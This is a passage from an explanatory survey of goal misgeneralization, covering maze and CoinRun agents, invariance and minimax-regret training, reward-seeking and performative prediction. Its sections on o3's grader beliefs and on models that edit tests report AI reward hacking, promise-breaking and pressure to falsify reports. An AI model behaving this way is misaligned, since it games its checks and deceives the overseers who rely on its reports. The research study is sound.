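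Wentworth later accepted that the others used "outer alignment" to describe only the reward, and restated the argument. In the new version, a good reward, robustness to distribution shift and full optimization are together enough to make a system aligned, whether or not it contains an optimizer. This is hard to dispute, but it covers only systems that are robust. Developers who can't guarantee robustness still need to know what their system will do when robustness fails, and Wentworth's argument doesn't settle whether knowing the system's goal would help them predict this.

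### Color channels and mixed goals

The best evidence for describing agents by their features comes from the yellow-line maze. To test their color-channel explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the textured backgrounds with black and trained 100 new agents. An agent that relies on the green channel should prefer both a green line and a yellow gem, which contains green, to a red line.

One of the two preferences accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. The idea that the agents simply wanted yellow objects gives no reason to expect this relationship. The feature account leaves the other 44% unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well.

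Other agents are hard to describe either way. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment in which they could specify some goals to the agent explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and often their choice between them was inexplicable. The researchers suggest that subtle features of the environment act like unintended instructions, determining which goal an agent pursues.

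A purely feature-based account would have predicted this kind of dependence, which contradicts the expectation that each agent has one stable goal. But it is easy to predict that some feature will matter. The result would support the critics more strongly if researchers knew the relevant features and could use them to forecast each choice.

A language model agent showed a similar mixture in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026). When a locked door blocked its path through a grid, the agent always collected the key, unlocked the door and reached its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the key was useless but still influenced what the agent did. We would expect an agent pursuing a goal to collect a key it needs, but the influence of a useless key is easier to explain as a learned response to keys.

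### Finding and moving a goal inside the maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the cheese-maze agents from Langosco and colleagues' experiments. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. Mini and colleagues put it elsewhere in about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner.

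The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time. One of them, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the outcome even after accounting for the number of steps between them. The agent seems to have responded partly to how close the cheese looked, regardless of the walls in between. Mini and colleagues conclude that it had several goals that depended on context, but a feature account would have predicted the same pattern.

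Their experiments on the network itself are more informative. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high numbers marked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in those 11 channels with numbers from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

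They also chose a position and set a single number there, one of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to a high value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

After this edit, the agent could find its way around the walls to the new location. This suggests that the network represents a destination at least partly separately from its ability to find a route, which is direct evidence that a goal and a capability can be separate. A critic can say that the edit simply made the agent detect cheese where there was none. A purely feature-based account would have predicted that the edit would affect the agent's moves, but not so readily that the agent could navigate to the new location.

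The separation is far from complete. The researchers measured control by the typical probability of each step along the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. The agent was also harder to redirect to places far from its usual path to the top right.

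Other edits worked in only one direction. Subtracting the activity associated with cheese made the agent less likely to go to it, but adding more had no effect. Adding activity associated with the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. A single adjustable goal should have responded in both directions. The 11 channels track the cheese, the intended goal, and Mini and colleagues did not find a similar set for the corner, the proxy that made this agent an example of goal misgeneralization.

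### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

When two systems behave differently on the same input, no feature of that input can explain the difference. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used this fact in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* to test what goal a language model was pursuing. OpenAI trained its model o3 partly by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring its answers. A model that tries to get a high score from the grader and one that tries to do what its developers want will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

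To separate them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents might describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions and users who prefer for-loops, two ways of building a list in the programming language Python. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models responded. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often they used comprehensions:

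gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The researchers gave the two parties opposing preferences because, in earlier trials, models that learned one party's preference often inferred that the others shared it.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of one o3 training run that included no safety training. They used three choices of coding style and compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew during training in all three comparisons. The gaps between the other parties changed much less.

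They then tested a morally significant choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while in the other's these preferences were reversed. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
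|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds that the model broke a promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports.

A purely feature-based account would have predicted little difference between the copies, because they received the same prompts. It can explain the results if the model's belief about the grader counts as a feature. That is a reasonable reading, but the model then has to recall what the grader wants and choose an action that fits, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by pursuing a goal. After seeing the results on coding style, the researchers also used the goal description to predict, correctly, that the later model's honesty would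 depend more on its beliefs about the grader.

This is probably the best evidence so far that "goal" can be more than a figure of speech. But it comes from only one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the other two. The researchers checked whether later versions of the model had simply absorbed the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none accounted for the change.

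They also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this mainly to that model being weakly trained.

The result doesn't show a sharp break with older research either. Højmark and colleagues introduce their subject with the CoinRun agent and the pneumonia classifier side by side, as systems that produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. The o3 case differs in that the proxy is the grading process itself. Designers can expose a classifier's reliance on the hospital by adding X-rays from other hospitals, but a model that correctly anticipates its grader will score well on any new example that the grader marks correctly.

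### Broad misbehavior after narrow training

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests meant to check their work. In the comparison of list comprehensions and for-loops, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. Learning only to edit test files would not obviously make a model adopt the grader's coding style.

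Since 2025, researchers have reported broader effects of this kind, which they call emergent misalignment. After developers fine-tune a language model (train it further) on a narrow set of examples, it misbehaves on unrelated questions. Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which training models to cheat on their tasks increased misaligned behavior on unfamiliar prompts. Under the simplest feature-based account, the misbehavior should have stayed close to the examples that taught it. The wider spread suggests that training changed something more general, such as the model's aims.

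A single new aim doesn't explain all the evidence, though. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misbehavior that results from narrow fine-tuning as broad but uneven across questions. The paper reports that a model's internal activity in response to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. It also reports that fine-tuning shifted the model's activity in similar ways for the training examples and the evaluation questions.

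These findings fit a more sophisticated feature account, in which misbehavior spreads to questions that the network already represents similarly to the training examples. This would explain the unevenness better than a single new goal that applied everywhere. But Zhang and colleagues measured these similarities inside the network, so a critic who relies on them is making a somewhat different argument from the original one, which was about misleading features in the data, such as snow behind a wolf.

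Inoculation prompting gives some support to the goal account. In this technique, developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the bad behavior, so the model no longer goes against what they appear to want. According to Højmark and colleagues, this can partly reduce the spread of bad behavior to other situations. The model may cheat in the same way with or without the instruction, so the spread seems to depend partly on whether the cheating goes against the developers' apparent wishes. A critic could answer that the instruction is just another feature of the input, and that the model has learned to misbehave mainly when it is present. Højmark and colleagues note that the technique can still lead to undesirable generalization.

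Emergent misalignment is therefore weaker evidence for learned goals than the o3 experiment is. A model can give bad answers to many unrelated questions without those answers serving any common purpose. To show that the model had acquired a goal, researchers would need to change which actions achieve that goal and see whether the model changed its behavior to match.

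## Whether methods from distribution-shift research prevent goal misgeneralization

Even if an agent's goal is separate from its skills, existing methods from distribution-shift research might keep that goal from misgeneralizing. Describing the problem as distribution shift would then be useful in practice, however goals are best defined. The evidence is strongest for the simplest method, making the training data more varied.

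### Varying the training levels

CoinRun's level generator already produces a lot of variety, and Langosco and colleagues think agents need such variety to misgeneralize a goal. An agent trained on a few levels can succeed by memorizing sequences of actions. Those sequences fail in new levels, so the agent has no general skill to apply to the wrong goal. But varying the layouts and obstacles does not separate the coin from the end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, their agents ran past it much less often, and higher percentages reduced this further.

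The failure was harder to remove in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because going to the exact corner no longer always earned the reward in training. Mini and colleagues examined an agent trained with a 5-by-5 region and found that it still sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese.

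Shah and colleagues fixed goal misgeneralization in CoinRun with surprisingly little variety in coin positions, moving the coin around only within the last 20% of the level. The training levels still had no coins near the start or in the middle, so importance weighting would have been undefined for most positions in the test. The agents learned to go to the coin anyway, presumably because running straight to the wall now missed some coins in training, and because a network that can detect a coin in one part of a level can often detect it in another.

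Langosco and colleagues partly explain these differences. They expect agents to learn a proxy that is easier to learn than the intended goal, either because it depends on simpler features or because it provides more frequent reward. The amount of variety an agent needs would then depend on how much easier the proxy is. Designers can't work that out from the reward function, so a percentage that is enough in one game may be too low in another.

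Designers also have to know what to vary. Moving the coin is an obvious remedy only if they suspect that its position matters. To separate the proxy from the goal, they would have had to change the ratio of keys to chests in the keys and chests game, and vary color and shape separately in the yellow-line maze. Varying the walls and backgrounds of either game would not have done this, however much they varied them.

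### Invariance methods and their record

Invariance methods are meant to make better use of whatever variety the data already contain. Risk extrapolation, which Langosco and colleagues suggested as a possible remedy, compares a model's losses in different training environments. In its simplest form, it minimizes

Σₑ Rᵉ(f) + k · Var(Rᵉ(f))

where Rᵉ(f) is the average loss of model f in environment e, the variance is taken across environments, and k sets the penalty for unequal losses.

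In the earlier numerical example with X1, X2 and Y, only the noise in X2 differs between environments A and B, so a model has equal errors in both only if it ignores X2. With a large enough k, risk extrapolation therefore produces a model that uses only X1, as invariant risk minimization does. Risk extrapolation can fail if the outcome itself is harder to predict in one environment, such as a hospital that treats more complicated cases. The best predictor then has unequal losses, so it is penalized.

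For CoinRun, suppose again that one generator places the coin at random in 2% of levels and another in 20%. An agent that always runs to the end loses an average of 0.2 points per level with the first generator and 2 points with the second. The two losses add up to 2.2 and have a variance of 0.81, so with k = 10 the penalty adds another 8.1. Risk extrapolation would count the proxy's failures much more heavily than ordinary training does. But if both generators always put the coin at the end, both losses are zero, so the penalty is zero too.

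On real images, invariance methods have rarely done better than ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test suite called DomainBed to compare methods using the same kind of network and the same amount of tuning. No specialized method beat empirical risk minimization by more than one percentage point on average.

DomainBed also showed that results depend on how engineers choose among the models they have trained. They can use held-out data from the training domains, leave out one training domain at a time, or use data from the test domain, which reveals some of what the test is meant to withhold. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for making this choice. In CoinRun, held-out levels with the coin at the end would not help engineers choose.

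*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) identified a more basic weakness in the method. Suppose the label y is either +1 or −1, and a classifier receives one reliable feature and two misleading ones. In environment A, the first misleading feature equals y plus noise and the second is only noise. In environment B, their roles are reversed. Neither misleading feature is reliable by itself, but their sum equals y plus the same amount of noise in both environments, so a model can use the sum and still satisfy the invariance condition. If both misleading features equal −y plus noise in a third environment, the sum will point to the wrong label there.

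Rosenfeld and colleagues proved a general version for linear models of this kind. If the environments don't outnumber the misleading features, some model that relies on misleading features meets the condition and has a lower training loss than the best model that ignores them. With more environments than misleading features, the method finds the right model except in special cases.

Their result for nonlinear networks is less encouraging. They constructed a model that uses the reliable features on nearly all inputs like those in training and the misleading features elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny, but on sufficiently different data it behaves much like an ordinarily trained model. It has the same form as Goodman's grue, because it follows the right rule only while conditions resemble those of training.

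The benchmarks may partly explain the invariance methods' poor results. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that many popular benchmarks don't change misleading features enough to penalize the models that rely on them. In these benchmarks, models that do well on familiar data also tend to do well on unfamiliar data, so ordinary training is hard to beat. In altered CoinRun, by contrast, agents with excellent training scores miss the coin. The results on images are therefore only weak evidence about whether invariance methods would help an agent with a proxy goal.

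*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) applied invariance to reinforcement learning by training agents on a representation for which one policy was best in every training domain. In linear control problems, grid worlds and a door-opening task, these agents did better in unseen domains than agents from standard training. But the study measured performance without distinguishing agents that pursued the wrong goal from agents that lost their skills. None of the CoinRun and maze studies described so far trained agents with invariant risk minimization or risk extrapolation. The review of proposed remedies in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* doesn't mention such a test either, so Langosco and colleagues' 2021 suggestion apparently remains untested on goal misgeneralization.

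### Choosing levels by regret

The minimax-regret study did test an older idea on misgeneralized goals. An agent's regret in a level θ is the difference between the best possible expected reward and the reward its policy π can expect:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected total reward under the intended goal. Ordinary training maximizes the average of V over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax-regret training instead supposes that an adversary chooses the distribution of levels, Λ, to make the agent's regret as large as possible, and looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

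minimize over π: max_Λ G(π; Λ)

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax-regret criterion in 1951. In 2020, reinforcement learning researchers proposed using it to train agents, hoping that the agents would learn faster and handle difficult levels better.

Suppose the coin is at a random spot in 0.5% of training levels and at the end in the rest, and a perfect score in any level is 1. Training has produced two policies. One runs to the end without mistakes, and the other goes to the coin but occasionally makes a mistake.

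| Policy | Score, coin at end | Score, random coin | Average training score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to the end | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Go to the coin | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Ordinary training selects the policy that runs to the end because its average reward is higher. The policy that goes to the coin scores far better under minimax regret, however rare randomly placed coins are.

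An adversary that selects levels for the lowest score could fail to distinguish the two policies. If the coin is unreachable in some levels, every policy scores zero there, so both policies have the same worst score. An adversary that selects levels for high regret would not choose these, because regret is zero when no other policy could do better. An appendix to the study confirms that training for the best worst-case score can still lead to goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little reward to any policy.

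The study proves two theorems about what it calls a proxy-distinguishing shift, in which distinguishing levels are more common in use than in training. The first is the result described earlier, that ordinary training may return a policy that pursues the proxy in use. The second concerns policies whose largest regret is within a small tolerance ε of the smallest achievable. Every such policy satisfies

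V(π; use) ≥ max_π′ V(π′; use) − ε

The proof assumes that an agent observes everything about its level, so some policy has zero regret in every level. The smallest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε under any distribution the adversary could choose, including the one the agent meets in use. In the earlier example with ε = 1%, ordinary training could return an agent that loses more than 80 points out of 100 in use, while any agent that satisfies the minimax condition to the same tolerance loses at most one.

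Unlike importance weighting, this guarantee doesn't require the training distribution to include every kind of level at a useful rate. But the adversary must be able to produce every kind of level that might come up in use, and the reward must be correct in all of them. CoinRun's reward is correct wherever the coin is, but in the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, the adversary couldn't calculate regret until someone decided which object was the right one.

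If the agent sees only part of its level, even the best policy may have some regret, so the bound has to allow for it.

### Tests of regret-based training

The researchers tested the theory in three grid worlds where a mouse moves through a maze. In most training levels of the first world, the cheese is in the top left corner. In the second, it is usually on the same square as a dish. The third is a version of keys and chests in which most training levels have three keys and ten chests, and the test levels have ten keys and three chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and tested agents only on distinguishing levels.

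They compared three training methods. Domain randomization draws levels from a fixed mixture, as ordinary training does. Robust prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the stored levels, producing similar levels that the agent may find just as difficult.

Domain randomization led to goal misgeneralization in the corner game and in keys and chests unless about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent it. Below these percentages, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes and earned high rewards for the proxy goal in the test, so they had kept their skills. In the corner game, every regret-based method avoided the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some avoided it at lower percentages.

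These results depended on how well the researchers could estimate regret. For one version, they used a graph algorithm to calculate the highest reward available in each level. When ACCEL used this exact figure, it was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. Calculations like this are possible for small mazes but not for most real tasks.

The more practical estimate compares the agent's average score in a level with the highest score it has achieved there. This can fail when the agent has never done well. For example, if the best possible score is 10 but the agent has never scored more than 2 and now averages 2, its true regret is 8 and its estimated regret is zero. Training would then drop a level that the agent needs. In keys and chests, the distinguishing levels had few chests, so high scores were especially unlikely to occur by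 chance. ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization in that game.

Replay also can't help with a kind of level that never appears. When no training levels were distinguishing, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization only if its random edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. This requires less foresight than adding the right levels by hand, but designers still have to allow an edit that does this, such as moving the cheese.

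These experiments are the best practical support for the critics. The regret-based methods predate this study, and their inventors developed them to make agents more capable. The methods don't require anyone to name the proxy or recognize a distinguishing level. The distinction between goals and capabilities helped the researchers state the theorems and interpret the results, but the training algorithms don't use it.

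The researchers expect regret-based training to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating situations where an agent goes wrong. That seems plausible for tasks where the reward is easy to check. But the researchers assume that the reward is correct, and when it is hard to check, a better adversary will find more situations where it may be wrong.

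### Asking which goal is meant

When training doesn't distinguish two goals and nobody has a reward for the new situation, engineers can try to learn both goals and then ask which one is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a method of this kind for supervised learning. The method trains several predictors that all fit the labelled data but disagree as much as possible on unlabelled data from the new distribution. Engineers then choose one by testing the predictors on a few extra labelled examples or by looking at which features each one uses.

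For CoinRun, this might produce one predictor that assigns value to the coin and another that assigns value to the wall. One labelled level with the coin in the middle would be enough to choose between them. With eight rival goals, three labelled levels would be enough if each ruled out half of the goals left. The method needs unlabelled examples from the new setting, so it is a form of domain adaptation and can't prepare an agent for a change that nobody has seen. It also helps only if the intended goal is among the hypotheses it finds.

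Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a related approach, concept extrapolation, to CoinRun in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. Concept extrapolation aims to extend a concept learned in training to situations where the features that usually occur together no longer do. They report that their agent overcame the CoinRun failure without any new reward information from the altered levels. The result suggests that designers may not always need to provide rewards for altered levels, although researchers already understood the ambiguity in this game.

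An agent could also ask for help while it is acting. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* tested several rules for deciding when a CoinRun agent should ask a supervisor. Asking for help improved performance consistently, but rules based on the agent's internal state tended to trigger a request only after the agent had made its mistake. Further tests suggested that the network did not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent had no internal sign that it was about to miss the coin, and methods that rely on such signs would be least useful when the network has not learned to represent the intended goal.

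Another possibility is to give the learner more information about what people want. According to the minimax-regret study's review, Giulio Starace investigated in 2023 whether describing the task in ordinary language could shift an agent's inductive bias toward the intended goal. An instruction such as "get the coin" distinguishes between goals that the training levels don't, if the agent has learned to connect the word "coin" with the object.

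In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model to supervise a maze agent. The language model examined the agent's behavior and suggested situations where the agent might fail. The researchers ran the agent in those situations, had the language model choose between the resulting behaviors, and trained a reward model on those choices. They then used the reward model to train the agent further in its original mazes. The agent's choice of goal improved markedly, especially when the original training had partly distinguished the true goal from the proxy.

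The language model only had to provide reasonable guesses about what could go wrong and what the designers would want, so it didn't have to be good at solving mazes. The reward in the original mazes could not provide this information. This is an advantage over methods that use only the agent's own data. But the outcome then depends on whether the language model's judgments are reliable in unusual situations, and designers still need some way to check them.

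### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Training in varied environments can make a proxy such as location less useful, but it doesn't affect every proxy this way. A model that tries to predict what its grader will score highly can do well in any environment that the grader scores, so adding environments may make this strategy more useful compared with habits that work in only one environment.

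Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for studying this kind of effect. The framework, called trait selection decomposition, measures which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

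A trait can spread even if training never rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small artificial policy that chooses from a fixed list of actions. Each action's reward depended only on its hidden quality, but some actions also had a trait. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative. It couldn't spread if none of the available actions had it.

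The paper analyzes these changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes a population. In the simplest case, training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its reward. The change in a trait's frequency is then

Δ(average trait) = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Suppose half of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these get the reward 60% of the time, while the others get it 40% of the time. The covariance between this reasoning and the reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of attempts that involve it rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. This happens because reasoning about the grader is correlated with success, even though nobody meant to encourage it.

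An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, uses a simplified model to explain why variety could increase this effect. In the model, every attempt either involves reasoning about reward or follows a habit specific to its environment. Both approaches improve with practice and can eventually reach a perfect score. In a single environment, reasoning about reward can win if it starts more successful and the habit doesn't catch up too quickly. It can also win from an equal start if it improves fast enough.

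With many environments, practice in one can also improve performance in others. If training consists of a million attempts in a single environment, a local habit, one that helps only in that environment, could be practiced in all of them. If the attempts are split evenly across 10,000 environments, each local habit could get at most 100 attempts, while a general skill at anticipating graders could improve in every environment. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking became more likely as the variety of environments increased, provided that it gave an advantage on average at the start and carried over between environments at least as well as the local skills did. The rarer reward-seeking was before training, the more environments it needed to become dominant.

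The post acknowledges that these assumptions are strong. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model reasoning about reward, and that every attempt fits into one of two categories. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training could therefore strengthen many useful general skills, and the post's model doesn't show that reward-seeking would gain more than they do.

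If the prediction is correct, it limits how much the older methods can help. A model that reliably anticipates its grader has no regret in any environment the grader scores, so searching for regret would not lead an adversary to select environments that expose the model. The minimax-regret theorem would still hold if the grader always rewarded what the designers intended, including in situations where the model predicted that nobody was checking. But that would require evaluators to recognize every failure that matters.

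Evidence from larger models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open language model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Neither experiment compared varied training with narrow training using the same amount of compute, so their different results don't show whether variety makes reward-seeking more likely.

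## Distribution shift that a system causes itself

Importance weighting and the error bound from domain adaptation both assume that the model's behavior doesn't affect q, the distribution the model is used on. This is reasonable for a car's camera system at night, but not for a traffic forecast, because drivers who hear that a road is clear will take it, which changes the traffic being forecast.

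Economists argued about this long before machine learning existed. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern held that any authoritative forecast of the economy would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, describe the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, then a graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. The forecast at that point comes true even after everyone has read it.

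Machine learning theory mostly left out such feedback until 2020, when two groups, one from learning theory and one from AI safety, began studying it separately.

### Performative prediction

A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. They replace the fixed distribution of learning theory with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters θ. Changing θ can change the distribution of inputs, the relation between inputs and outcomes, or both, so the map allows for covariate shift and concept shift. In causal terms, D(θ) is the distribution that results from an intervention setting the model's parameters to θ.

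The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

Here z stands for an input together with its outcome. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model meets a different condition, which is that no other model does better on the data the stable model produces. Engineers usually respond to distribution shift by retraining, and each round of retraining picks

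θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

The stable models are those that retraining leaves unchanged.

Retraining doesn't always settle down. Suppose the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A model that minimizes squared error will then forecast 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever. Perdomo and colleagues rule out such cases with three quantities:

- ε limits how strongly the data respond. Moving θ by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε, measured by the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
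- γ is the least curvature of the loss in θ, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to it by at most εβ/γ. They also proved that if any one of the assumptions is dropped, there are cases in which retraining never converges.

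### An example with numbers

The following example is invented for illustration and doesn't come from Perdomo and colleagues. A video site decides how heavily to promote one type of video. Promotion at level θ costs ½θ² and brings in zθ, where z is a viewer's interest in such videos, so the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = ½θ² − zθ

Promotion also makes viewers more interested, and z averages 1 + 0.25θ. For any fixed audience, the best θ equals the average interest. If the site starts with no promotion and retrains after each change, it goes through these steps:

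| Promotion in use | Average interest it produces | Best promotion for that interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 1.3125 | 1.3125 |
| 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The last row is the stable point that the sequence approaches. Here γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each round reduces the distance to that point to a quarter of what it was.

The site could do better if it took its own influence into account. Its performative risk is

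PR(θ) = ½θ² − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ

which is lowest at θ = 2. The loss there is −1, compared with about −0.89 at the stable point. But the data available at the stable point give no hint of this. With average interest still at 4/3, a promotion level of 2 would have a loss of about −0.67, which looks worse. It pays off only once the extra promotion has raised interest to 1.5.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into two parts that fit this case exactly. If φ is the model now in use, then

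PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

where Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of θ on the distribution D. They call a reduction in the first term learning and a reduction in the second steering. Moving from 4/3 to 2 makes the first term worse by 0.22, but steering the audience gains 0.33. They also compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

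Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model, the loss curves strongly enough, and the loss doesn't change too fast with z. When the response is stronger, the two can be far apart even when retraining converges. If each unit of promotion raised interest by 0.6 instead of 0.25, retraining would settle at 2.5, but the site's loss would keep falling without limit as promotion increased.

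### Incentives that training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, worried about the second kind of improvement. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm causes. They don't consider it bad in itself. A collision alarm that works well makes its own warnings come true less often, as intended. A news recommender that raises its accuracy by driving away readers with unusual tastes also changes its inputs, but its designers wanted better predictions about the readers they had.

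Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behavior is present if the behavior would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn the behavior more often than chance, and hidden if it wouldn't. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. Designers routinely rely on incentives staying hidden. For example, a classifier would score better if it memorized the test set, so designers keep the test set out of its training data.

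The researchers tested which algorithms keep an incentive hidden by building tasks so simple that any learner able to detect the incentive should act on it. In one of these unit tests, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. A guess above 0.5 for the second number makes the first number exactly zero on the next step. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but removes the first number's variance from the next step. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test because it adjusts each guess to the current error and cannot credit the guess with the later benefit.

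The result changed when the researchers added meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts the learning process itself. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to guess above 0.5 has an easier task later, so it gets a better score and is copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, although the loss function was the same.

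In the other unit test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its reward in the next round by one point, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. The designers tell the agent to maximize only its current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation counts as a failure because it shows that the agent is influencing its own future. Population-based training again produced failures, more often with larger populations and shorter intervals between rounds of copying.

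Some failures occurred even when copying happened after every step, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because of a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is now collecting the extra point. They tested this without meta-learning, using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time, but without a favorable starting point it always learned to defect.

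None of these learners has to plan or represent the future to cause a shift. Selection is enough to produce the behavior, much as the Price equation describes traits spreading because they are correlated with reward. This makes the concern more credible than if it depended on a scheming agent, but it also makes the learners poor examples of systems with goals.

### The recommender simulation

The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small network predicted which article each user would click on and used its prediction to choose the top story. Showing a story to one type of user increased that type's interest in similar stories, which is concept shift. It also made those users more or less likely to return, depending on how much the story interested them, which is covariate shift. In each of 20 trials, the researchers compared 20 networks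 trained in the ordinary way with 20 trained using population-based training.

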